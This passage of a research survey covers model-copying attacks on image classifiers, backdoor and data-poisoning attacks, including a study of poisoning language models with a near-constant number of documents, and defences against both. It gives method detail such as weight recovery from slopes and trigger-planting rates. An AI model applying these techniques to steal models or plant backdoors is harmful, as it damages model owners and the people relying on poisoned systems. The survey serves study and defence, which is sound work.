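An earlier attack, Copycat CNN (2018), also seemed to work well with unrelated pictures. According to Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 94.0% accuracy with 3.4 million unrelated pictures and 90.0% with 269,000 relevant ones, compared with 95.3% for the original. Because the attack used so many more unrelated pictures, these results are little evidence of which kind is better.

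Jagielski and colleagues attacked a far larger classifier. Its developers had trained its 193 million weights on a billion Instagram pictures, and it classified 84.2% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. The simulated attacker had ImageNet's photographs without their labels and queried the classifier on about a tenth of them, roughly 130,000. The best copy reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels for those photographs, so the classifier's answers were slightly more useful for training than the correct labels. When the attacker queried the classifier on all 1.3 million photographs, the copy's top five predictions included the correct label 94.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a network trained on ImageNet's labels and 97.2% for the original. The attack therefore saved the attacker the work of labelling her pictures, but the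 copy acquired only a small part of what the original had gained from training on the Instagram pictures.

Attackers can also use fewer queries by training the copy on guessed labels for images they have not submitted to the original model. On CIFAR-10, a copy made with 250 queries reached 88.0% accuracy with this technique and 53.4% without it. With 4,000 queries, the technique raised the copy's accuracy to 93.3%, compared with 95.8% for the original. However, the unlabeled images were the original model's training set, which few attackers would have.

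Fidelity is harder to achieve by training. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same set of answers, using small pictures of clothing. When they fixed the starting weights and the order of the pictures, leaving only tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic, agreement on test pictures still reached at most 93.7%. With nothing fixed, it was 93.4%. Agreement on random noise was only about 60%. An attacker with the original's exact training data would face the same limit.

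### Recovering a small network exactly

To get past this limit, Jagielski and colleagues went back to calculating the weights directly, this time for networks with one hidden layer whose units replace negative numbers with zero. The output of such a network is made up of flat pieces, so if the attacker moves the input along a straight line, each raw score changes at a constant rate until a hidden unit switches on or off and the rate shifts.

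An attacker can work out one unit's weights from each bend. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, replaces negative results with zero, and contributes three times the result to a raw score. At the bend, the slope changes by 6 in the direction of x₁ and by 3 in the direction of x₂, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. If the attacker increases both inputs together, the slope changes by 3 rather than 9, so the weights have opposite signs. She cannot find their absolute size, but she doesn't need it, because doubling a unit's weights and constant term and halving the weight on its output leaves every answer the same. She uses further queries to find which side of the bend the unit is active on. Once she has done this for every hidden unit, she can find the last layer's weights by solving a set of linear equations.

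Copies of MNIST networks with up to 50,000 weights agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test digits. With 100,000 weights, the copy and the original disagreed on two. Copying the smallest network took about 150,000 queries, and copying the one with 100,000 weights took about 1.2 million. Rare errors in measuring the slopes did more damage to copies of larger networks, but a short round of training afterwards repaired most of it. The copy of a network with 400,000 weights still reached 99.3% agreement.

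The attack assumes that the service returns raw scores to about 16 significant digits. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that rounding the scores, leaving some out or returning only labels would defeat it. The method also does not work on deeper networks, where bends from different layers are mixed and small errors in one layer grow in the next. The researchers also proved that some networks take an impractical number of queries to copy exactly, so any efficient method has to assume something about its target.

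### How much the attacker already has

In most of these experiments, the attacker starts with a collection of pictures, a network already trained on ImageNet, and access to full confidence scores. Atli and colleagues asked whether Knockoff Nets would still be a threat if the attacker started with less. Five of the models they copied had, like the copies, started from a network trained on ImageNet. The attack worked much less well on two smaller classifiers trained from scratch. The copy of a traffic-sign classifier with 91.5% accuracy reached only 54.5%, and the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.5% accuracy reached 61.4%.

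In a separate comparison, Atli and colleagues gave the attacker only labels. The bird copy's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0%, but the traffic-sign copy's hardly changed, from 92.4% to 91.6%. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a label alone leaves out more information when there are 200 classes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell for the copy of the ten-class CIFAR-10 model, from 71.1% to 53.6%. The choice of pictures also mattered. Copies trained on answers to retina scans reached 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy on the other four tasks.

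However, Atli and colleagues did not conclude that copying is a minor threat. They argued that a realistic attacker would know what the hosted model is for and could do better than Knockoff Nets by collecting suitable pictures from search engines or data vendors.

Oliynyk and colleagues tested such attackers more systematically. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked each in 180 ways, varying the copy's design, the pictures and the number of queries. The attacker saw only labels. The table shows the accuracy of copies of a classifier trained from scratch to 93.6% accuracy. Each copy started from a medium-sized network already trained on ImageNet.

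| Attacker's pictures | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original's training pictures | 82.3% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Pictures of the same ten classes from another collection | 71.3% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Pictures from an image generator | 66.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |

Training the original model from scratch did not protect it, although the earlier result had suggested it would. The two studies are compatible if the deciding factor is how well the attacker's pictures suit the task, since Atli and colleagues had used general photographs against their small classifiers. In the top row, the copy became more accurate than the original, helped by what its starting network had learned from ImageNet.

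That head start matters most when queries are scarce. In attacks that used the original training pictures against the smallest of the three classifiers, a copy trained from scratch reached 50% after 1,000 queries, while one that started from a network trained on ImageNet reached 82%. After 45,000 queries the gap was five points. The two copies also differed in design, so the head start may not explain the whole gap.

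Attackers without pictures of their own had previously needed millions of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues got above 75% accuracy with 10,000 queries by using generated pictures and a method that picks the most informative ones to send. But these attackers would have trouble telling how well they had done, because copies trained on generated pictures scored over 93% on other generated pictures even when they classified only two-thirds of real ones correctly.

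The study also helps to explain why fidelity levels off. Copies that had the same design as their originals and were trained on the same pictures reproduced 95–98% of the originals' correct answers but only 21–51% of their mistakes. A more accurate original makes fewer mistakes and is therefore easier to copy faithfully. These results come from one collection with ten everyday classes, many of which resemble ImageNet's, so the starting network may help less with other kinds of images, such as medical scans.

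### What a fidelity score leaves open

Two copies can have the same fidelity and still differ from the original on different inputs. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) studied how much such copies can vary. They copied classifiers for medical images, census records and financial text, then made thousands of slightly different versions of each copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units.

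With chest X-rays, the versions agreed with the original about 96% of the time. At the lowest setting, at least one of the 5,000 versions disagreed with the unaltered copy on any given X-ray in about 30% of cases, and at the highest setting in over 70%. Yet no single version disagreed with that copy on more than about 4% of the X-rays. The high percentages come largely from adding up small disagreements across thousands of versions, whereas a thief would have just one. Baltz and colleagues did not alter the originals in the same way, so the experiment does not show that copies are less stable than other classifiers. But all the versions were close variants of one copy, and independent attacks might produce copies that differ more.

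A few disagreements between the copy and the original would hardly matter to someone selling a cheap imitation, but they matter more to an attacker who needs to know how the original will treat a particular input, or to anyone who assumes that a faithful copy is equally fair. In the census experiments, copies with similar fidelity differed in how unequally they treated Black and white people.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

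*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviews more than a hundred papers on model-copying attacks and the defences against them. It reports that attackers can fool many of the defences and that others work only under specific conditions.

The simplest defence is to give less detailed answers. Rounding confidence scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attacks of Tramèr and colleagues. Rounding to two or three weakened them, but they still did far better than attacks that used labels alone. Rounding protected some decision trees much better, because more leaves then had the same score. Jagielski and colleagues found that returning only the top five of 1,000 scores made almost no difference to training-based attacks. Returning only the label is a stronger defence, as the bird classifier shows, but customers then cannot tell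 a confident answer from a near tie, so they don't know which cases to send to a person.

A service can also watch for customers who seem to be copying its model. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring how much a customer's successive queries differ. For ordinary customers, these differences roughly follow a bell curve. Many early attacks made new queries by slightly altering old ones, which distorts the curve. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected every earlier attack with no false alarms.

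Knockoff Nets, however, uses natural photographs, which produce a fairly normal curve. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set PRADA to let through 95% of honest queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It also let through 95.5% of an attacker's queries, which were photographs from a similar collection with other classes.

Atli and colleagues instead trained a detector to recognise pictures unrelated to the hosted model's task. For four of their five classifiers, it caught between 93% and 99% of the Knockoff Nets queries and wrongly flagged between 1% and 7% of legitimate queries. For the classifier that recognises 256 kinds of object, whose pictures resemble ImageNet's, it caught 63% of the Knockoff Nets queries and wrongly flagged 44% of legitimate ones, which would make the service unusable.

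D-ADD combines detection with false answers. It compares an account's most recent 16 or 32 queries with the training data, class by class, using the features that the network itself extracts. If the two differ too much, the account gets random labels. In the CIFAR-10 test where PRADA let through 95.5% of the attacker's queries, D-ADD's detector let through 0.03%. It let through 3–6% when the honest customers' pictures also came from a different source than the training data. The check adds less than five milliseconds per query. But the detection figures again assume that the service wrongly flags 5% of honest queries, and a customer whose query is flagged gets a random answer without knowing it. A shop sorting product photographs might tolerate this, but a clinic could not. The owner can make the detector less strict, but it will then miss more attacks.

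Both detectors depend on the attacker's pictures looking different from those of honest customers. Mei and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that someone with enough suitable pictures could train a comparable model without stealing anything. But pictures are often much easier to get than labels, and the thief in the billion-image experiment wanted labels. Atli and colleagues consider an attacker with suitable pictures realistic and accept that their own detector would be no better than guessing against her. She could also spread her queries over many accounts, making a pattern in any one account harder to spot. Limiting the number of queries or charging for a large number in advance would slow her down, but would also shut out small customers.

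An owner who changes a few answers for every user doesn't have to identify attackers, but the changes must be rare for the service to remain useful. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two such defences that altered about 1% of labels, and in most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than one percentage point. An owner can also use rare false answers as a watermark. A copy that has learned them will repeat them, which gives the owner evidence of the theft, but only if the thief lets outsiders query the copy.

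## Laboratory experiments on planted triggers

A copied model that repeats planted false answers has learned them from a few odd training examples. An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a backdoor in the same way. Since 2017, researchers have measured how much influence an attacker needs and how often defenders can find the backdoor.

### Why training picks up a trigger

Suppose an attacker takes 100 pictures of stop signs, adds a yellow sticker to each, labels them "speed limit" and mixes them with 9,900 ordinary pictures. A network that ignores the sticker will recognise the stop signs and might give "speed limit" a probability of 0.01. The cross-entropy loss on each poisoned picture is then 4.6, or 460 in total. If the ordinary pictures have an average loss of 0.02, their total is 198. The poisoned pictures are 1% of the training set but produce 70% of the loss, so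 much of the training goes into fitting their false labels.

The sticker predicts the planted label better than anything else in the 100 pictures, because all of them have it and no other picture does. The network could memorise the pictures one by one, but weights that respond to the sticker and raise the score for "speed limit" produce the planted label for all 100 at once, without reducing accuracy on the other 9,900. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue that a network's inner layers amplify the trigger because it is a strong clue to the label.

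An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because the test pictures have no stickers. The weights that respond to the sticker then have no effect, and the model scores as well as one without a backdoor. Testing every possible trigger is impractical. Even a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, each black or white, can have 65,536 patterns and 625 positions on an MNIST digit, or about 41 million combinations, and an attacker could use many other kinds of trigger.

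Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas an attacker plants a backdoor on purpose. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because networks are supposed to recognise particular features and treat them specially.

### Attackers who control the whole training process

In the study by Gu and colleagues, a customer chooses a network's design and a dishonest contractor trains it. Because the contractor cannot change the design, she cannot add a second network that looks for the trigger and overrides the first. She has to find weights that make one ordinary network both perform its normal task and respond to the trigger.

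This was easy on MNIST. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in a corner that is always dark in the original images. The researchers trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to misread one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases slightly lower. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger. In a harder version, the network had to classify every digit with the trigger as the next one up, so it still had to recognise the digit. It did this for over 99% of them, and its error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without the backdoor.

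For a more realistic test, the researchers used 8,612 pictures of American road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They digitally pasted triggers onto the signs, using a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. But the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of real speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor, so a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

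The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a backdoor trained on images with the trigger pasted in can respond to a real object, but one photograph isn't enough to tell how reliably it would do so from a moving car.

Many developers adapt a downloaded network to a new task by retraining only its last layers. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive this retraining. They used a network for American road signs with a backdoor that made it choose a wrong label at random, and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs.

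| Original network | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, strengthened version | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The ordinary backdoor survived in a weaker form. The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points in the honest network. The average drop of 25% in the paper's abstract comes from the strengthened version, in which the researchers amplified the units that responded only to the trigger. That version was 25 points less accurate than the honest network on marked signs. It was also less accurate on clean signs, which a customer could notice if she had an honest network to compare it with.

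### Attackers who control only a few examples

An attacker who trains the whole network can poison as much of the data as she likes. The smallest poisoned share that Gu and colleagues reported on MNIST was 10%. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker. She knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data, and can only slip in a few labelled pictures, as a dishonest employee on a data-collection team might. She wants to make a face-recognition system mistake anyone who wears certain glasses for a person with access to a building.

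The researchers used about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. They pasted purple sunglasses onto 57 faces, labelled all of them as the target person and added them to the training data. The trained network identified more than 90% of faces with these sunglasses as the target, and other glasses never set off the backdoor. Its accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

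Fifty-seven poisoned pictures would make up around a tenth of those under an average target's name, because the collection has about 470 pictures per person. The attack is therefore less surprising than it sounds when the pictures are counted as a share of the whole collection, which is less than 0.01%. Training also drew the same number of pictures of each person in every pass through the data. Tran and colleagues used similar shares in their tests on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to a class of 5,000. The smaller number sometimes did not plant the backdoor reliably.

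The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. Chen and colleagues made the glasses so faint in the training pictures that a person would hardly notice them. With 57 examples, the purple sunglasses still worked, but large black-framed reading glasses had an attack success rate of only 7.25%. The researchers suggest that the network learned the sunglasses more easily because they cover more of the face. With 577 examples, every pair of glasses they tried worked more than 90% of the time. A much narrower backdoor needed only five examples, which were slightly altered copies of one person's photograph labelled with another person's name. In all ten trials, the network then identified the first person's photograph as the second person.

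Five friends of the researchers also posed in real glasses. The researchers tested each friend on a network poisoned with 20 real photographs of the other four, plus faces from the original collection with the glasses added digitally. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned examples were enough for two of the five to set off the backdoor in every photograph. The other three did not always set it off, even with 200.

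Researchers have also tested whether backdoors in language models depend more on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. In October 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiments of this kind up to then, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving larger models more text. The largest learned from more than 40 times as much text as the smallest, yet planting a backdoor took nearly the same number of poisoned documents. An attacker would therefore not need to poison more documents when a developer trains a bigger model on more data. The experiments stop at 13 billion weights, so applying this conclusion to larger models is an extrapolation. The researchers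 also put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not test how easily an outsider could do so, for example through public web datasets.

### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

Someone inspecting the training data could spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning avoids this by using pictures whose labels look correct.

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used poisoned pictures to make a network misclassify one particular test picture. The attack needed no trigger and did not lower the network's overall accuracy. One poisoned picture could be enough when the victim adapted a network someone else had trained, but a reliable attack took about 50 when the victim trained the whole network. The attacker doesn't need to control the labels, because she could leave a picture where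 a data collector will find it, and the collector would give it the label she wants.

A backdoor that works on many pictures is harder to plant this way. If the training set contains ordinary pictures of dogs with a sticker added and the correct label "dog", the network can recognise the dogs without the sticker, so using the sticker hardly lowers the loss. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, solved this by making the pictures harder to classify. The pictures still look plausible for their label to a person, but the usual clues are less useful for classifying them, so the network relies more on the trigger, which is easier to learn.

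### Finding poisoned pictures in the training data

The simplest check is to look for unusual pictures. Chen and colleagues averaged all the training pictures and removed the 5% that differed most from the average, but this caught no poisoned pictures in either attack they tried it on. A small sticker or a pair of glasses changes a picture far less than an unusual background does.

Tran and colleagues looked for unusual pictures inside the network instead, where training has amplified the trigger. Their method first trains a network on the suspect data. For each picture *i* in a class, it records R(xᵢ), the list of numbers that one of the later layers produces. It subtracts the class average R̄, finds the direction *v* in which these lists vary most, and gives each picture an outlier score:

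τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The poisoned pictures form a small group away from the others, which widens the overall spread in their direction. They therefore tend to get the highest scores. The defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so she removes the highest-scoring pictures from every class and trains a new network on the rest.

The researchers also proved a condition under which the method is guaranteed to work. Let *p* be the poisoned share of the class and σ² an upper limit on the variance of both the clean and the poisoned pictures in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/p, there is a cut-off that catches all but a share *p* of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flags less than a share *p* of the clean ones. The averages must be at least 7.7σ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and 24.5σ apart when 1% is. The condition is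 therefore hardest to meet when the attacker uses few examples, though the method may still work when it is not met.

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the triggers were small marks, in some cases a single pixel. With 500 poisoned pictures in the target class, attack success rates ranged from 89.8% to 99.9%. The method left at most seven of the 500 in the data. After retraining, the networks gave marked pictures the attacker's label about as often as a network trained only on clean data. In the worst case, the method left 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures used in a weaker attack, but the success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned pictures.

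This method fails if the poisoned pictures look normal inside the network too. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on a clean-label attack with 100 poisoned pictures among 800. The researchers specified which class to search and set the defence to flag 135 pictures. It found none of the poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes, and about half of them at best.

### Finding a trigger in a finished model

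Someone who downloads a network usually can't inspect its training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, worked out how to search the network itself. Their idea is that a trigger provides a shortcut. Turning any road sign into a "speed limit" normally takes a large change, but in a backdoored network a small sticker is enough. For each class, the method looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign all pictures to it. It writes a patched picture as

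x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here Δ holds the patch's colours, and the mask *m* sets how far the patch replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The search uses gradients to minimise

loss(x′, target class) + λ·|m|

where |m| is the sum of the mask values, or roughly the number of pixels the patch covers, and λ determines how much the search favours small patches.

The method then checks whether any class has an unusually small patch. Suppose the patches for five classes cover 60, 70, 80, 90 and 12 pixels. The median is 70, and the distances from it are 10, 0, 10, 20 and 58. The median of those distances is 10, which is multiplied by 1.4826, a standard correction, to give a typical distance of 14.8. The 12-pixel patch is 58 pixels below the median, or 3.9 typical distances. Wang and colleagues treat a patch more than 2 typical distances below the median as a sign of a backdoor.

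The experiments covered six backdoored networks for digits, road signs and faces. All six scored above 3, while their six clean counterparts scored below 2. The method also identified the class that each attacker had targeted, although in one face network it wrongly flagged 23 of the other 1,282 people. The patches it found often resembled the real triggers. On MNIST, the attacker's square covered 16 pixels and the recovered patch covered about 12.

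A defender can use the recovered patch to remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained each network on correctly labelled pictures, some of which had the patch. Attack success rates fell from above 97% to at most 6.7%, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 3.6 percentage points. Much as in the Swedish experiment, retraining without the patch did little, leaving success rates above 93% in the four networks that the researchers had poisoned with Gu and colleagues' method.

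Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small and on few classes having one. In tests on road signs, it stopped working when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the picture, or when more than 8 of the 43 classes had triggers of their own. If a trigger works only on pictures of one class, the defender has to search every pair of classes, which takes much longer. Triggers that change the whole picture slightly are a more serious problem, because no small patch can reproduce them.

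### Screening pictures as they arrive

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, avoided making assumptions about the trigger's shape. They found that if they briefly trained a backdoored network on clean pictures with deliberately wrong labels, it forgot its normal task but kept its backdoor. When the original network and this damaged copy agree about a new picture, the likely reason is a trigger. The method also trains a second copy on correct labels, which weakens the backdoor and preserves the normal task. It takes the original network's label for each new picture and rejects the picture if

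(second copy's confidence in that label) / (damaged copy's confidence in that label)

is too low. The defender needs a small set of clean pictures, about 2,000 in the CIFAR-10 tests.

The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for five of the twelve attacks that Xie and colleagues tried. They tested Neural Cleanse for repairing the network and BaDExpert for filtering incoming pictures.

| Trigger | No defence | Neural Cleanse | BaDExpert |
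|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Faint image laid over the whole picture (Blend) | 91.9% | 90.5% | 11.4% |
| Pattern across the whole picture, correct labels (SIG) | 82.7% | 86.5% | 1.6% |
| Slight warping of the picture (WaNet) | 93.7% | 81.6% | 2.0% |
| A different trigger for each picture (Dynamic) | 99.1% | 6.7% | 16.3% |

Averaged over all twelve attacks, the success rate with BaDExpert was 5.1%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points because the filter rejected some legitimate pictures. On average, the filter rated a random picture with a trigger as more suspicious than a random clean one 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure fell to 87% against an attacker who designed her trigger to avoid the filter.

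Xie and colleagues point out that BaDExpert, like most backdoor defences, offers no guarantee. Theorists have proved that, under common cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find certain backdoors.

### Defences outside their original tests

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own defences. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knew about the defence. Clean-label attacks were rare. The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three image datasets.

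The table gives some of their averages for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 1% of the training pictures poisoned. NAD repairs a finished network by training it to imitate a cleaned-up copy, and Metasift works on the data before training.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BaDExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% |
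| Metasift | 22.7% | 12.3% |

BaDExpert preserved accuracy but let most attacks through, in sharp contrast to its inventors' results. Metasift blocked more attacks but made the network almost useless, even when nobody had poisoned the data. On ImageNet, however, only Metasift worked well. It held attack success to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%, while the other defences mostly failed to stop the attacks or ruined the network. Good results on one dataset therefore did not reliably predict good results on another.

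Abad and colleagues separately tested Neural Cleanse and two other methods for checking whether a network has a backdoor. The methods could detect BadNets triggers in different network designs, but they missed a clean-label attack called Narcissus when the attack succeeded. When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, attack success rates varied widely by chance for more than half of the defences.

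The benchmark probably underrates some defences, because Abad and colleagues used each one's default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have helped. This may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results for BaDExpert, which needs a threshold for rejecting pictures. But a defender who doesn't know whether her network has a backdoor, or what the trigger looks like, has no successful attacks to use for tuning.

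## Experiments on what classifiers rely on

A network learns a planted trigger because the trigger predicts the label in its training data. Ordinary photographs may also contain patterns that predict labels but that people don't notice. A classifier that used such patterns would do well on ordinary tests, but an attacker could fool it by changing the patterns slightly. Researchers have tested this explanation of adversarial examples by altering training pictures. They have also altered test pictures to find out which cues a network uses and how well it performs under new conditions.

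### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number calculated from a picture. For a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature *f* with an average value of zero is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than zero.

A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker changes every picture, within a set limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. Suppose a faint pattern has an average value of 0.3 in pictures of dogs and −0.3 in pictures of cats, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 without anyone noticing. The pattern is useful because it helps to classify ordinary pictures, but it is not robust, because the attacker can lower its average for dogs to −0.2, which indicates "cat". Ordinary training rewards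 only accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for relying on such patterns.

To find out whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features, the researchers built a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class and added a small perturbation that made the network assign the picture to that class.
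3. They gave the altered picture the target class as its label. A person would still see a cat, for example, but the label would be "deer".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose each picture's target class at random. In the other, they gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified ImageNet with fewer classes.

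| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result with fixed wrong labels is the more surprising one, because every cat in that training set was labeled "deer". A network that learned from the visible animals would call cats in the test set "deer" and get almost everything wrong. To get 43.7% right, the new network must have learned something true about deer from faint perturbations to pictures of cats.

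The size of the effect depends on how the labels are chosen. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and reported 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed wrong ones.

These features would also explain transfer, since networks trained for the same task would learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed wrong labels. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the first network.

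The researchers also tried to remove the fragile features from the training data. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a network with some robustness, although the training included no attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, this network's robust accuracy was 42.2% at a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. At 8/255 it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. The training data therefore affects robustness, but filtering it in this way is a poor substitute for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had developed fragile features of its own.

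### Objections to the features account

A perturbation towards "deer" might also slightly strengthen visible features, such as the general colour of a deer picture. When the labels are random, a new network could learn from these faint traces. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with ten features that were provably robust to small changes. A linear classifier trained on only those features reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels, so robust features could account for a substantial part of the new network's result. With the fixed wrong labels, the classifier reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-label result is therefore better evidence, even though the new network was less accurate in that experiment.

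*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network while ten similar networks still gave the correct label, and the search succeeded almost every time. The table compares these perturbations with ordinary ones of the same maximum size, 8/255. The last two columns show how a new network labelled unaltered test pictures after training on the perturbed pictures with fixed wrong labels.

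| Perturbation | Also fools a newly trained network | New network gives the correct label | New network gives the fixed wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

When trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned only that cats are called "deer", which is what a person would have learned from the same data. The perturbations exploited quirks of one network.

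Such quirks can appear even when the data has no fragile features. Nakkiran trained a network to tell black pictures from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and some wrong labels. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9. Once the network had fitted nearly every wrong label, a change of 0.01 made it misclassify almost every test picture. It had been robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels. Memorisation could also explain why the network that Cubuk and colleagues trained on shuffled labels was vulnerable, since no feature could predict such labels for a new digit.

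Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can have other causes. They had claimed only that useful, non-robust features exist and make networks vulnerable, so fixing every quirk in a network would not remove the vulnerability. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful, which supports the link between transfer and shared features.

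Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks exploit each weakness. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights and checked whether perturbations made for the original also changed the copies' answers. At a budget of 1/255, 64% of successful adversarial examples had almost no effect on the copies. This share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So at 8/255, the budget that most tests use, nearly all of these attacks altered features that the copies shared. The quirks still exist at that budget, though, since Nakkiran found them by searching for them.

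Training methods also affect the two weaknesses differently. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss, reduced the share of quirk-based examples at 1/255 from 64% to 28%. But it left the average L∞ perturbation needed to change the shared features at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

Another objection is to calling non-robust features "useful". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using three methods that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture, and then added a linear classifier on top. With contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same picture, the robust CIFAR-10 pictures gave 79% of the accuracy that ordinary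 pictures gave, and the non-robust ones gave 43%. With the least successful method, the non-robust pictures gave only 31% of the accuracy of ordinary ones. The two kinds of pictures had worked almost equally well when Ilyas and colleagues trained with labels. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor pattern that helps predict labels and does little else. This limits what the features can be good for, but it doesn't contradict the original experiment, which trained networks with labels.

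### Features that share space

In 2025 two groups of researchers argued that networks are vulnerable because of how they store features. A layer that outputs 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If the layer represents 100 features, many of their directions have to overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. If feature *i* has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the layer's reading for feature *j* is

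aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

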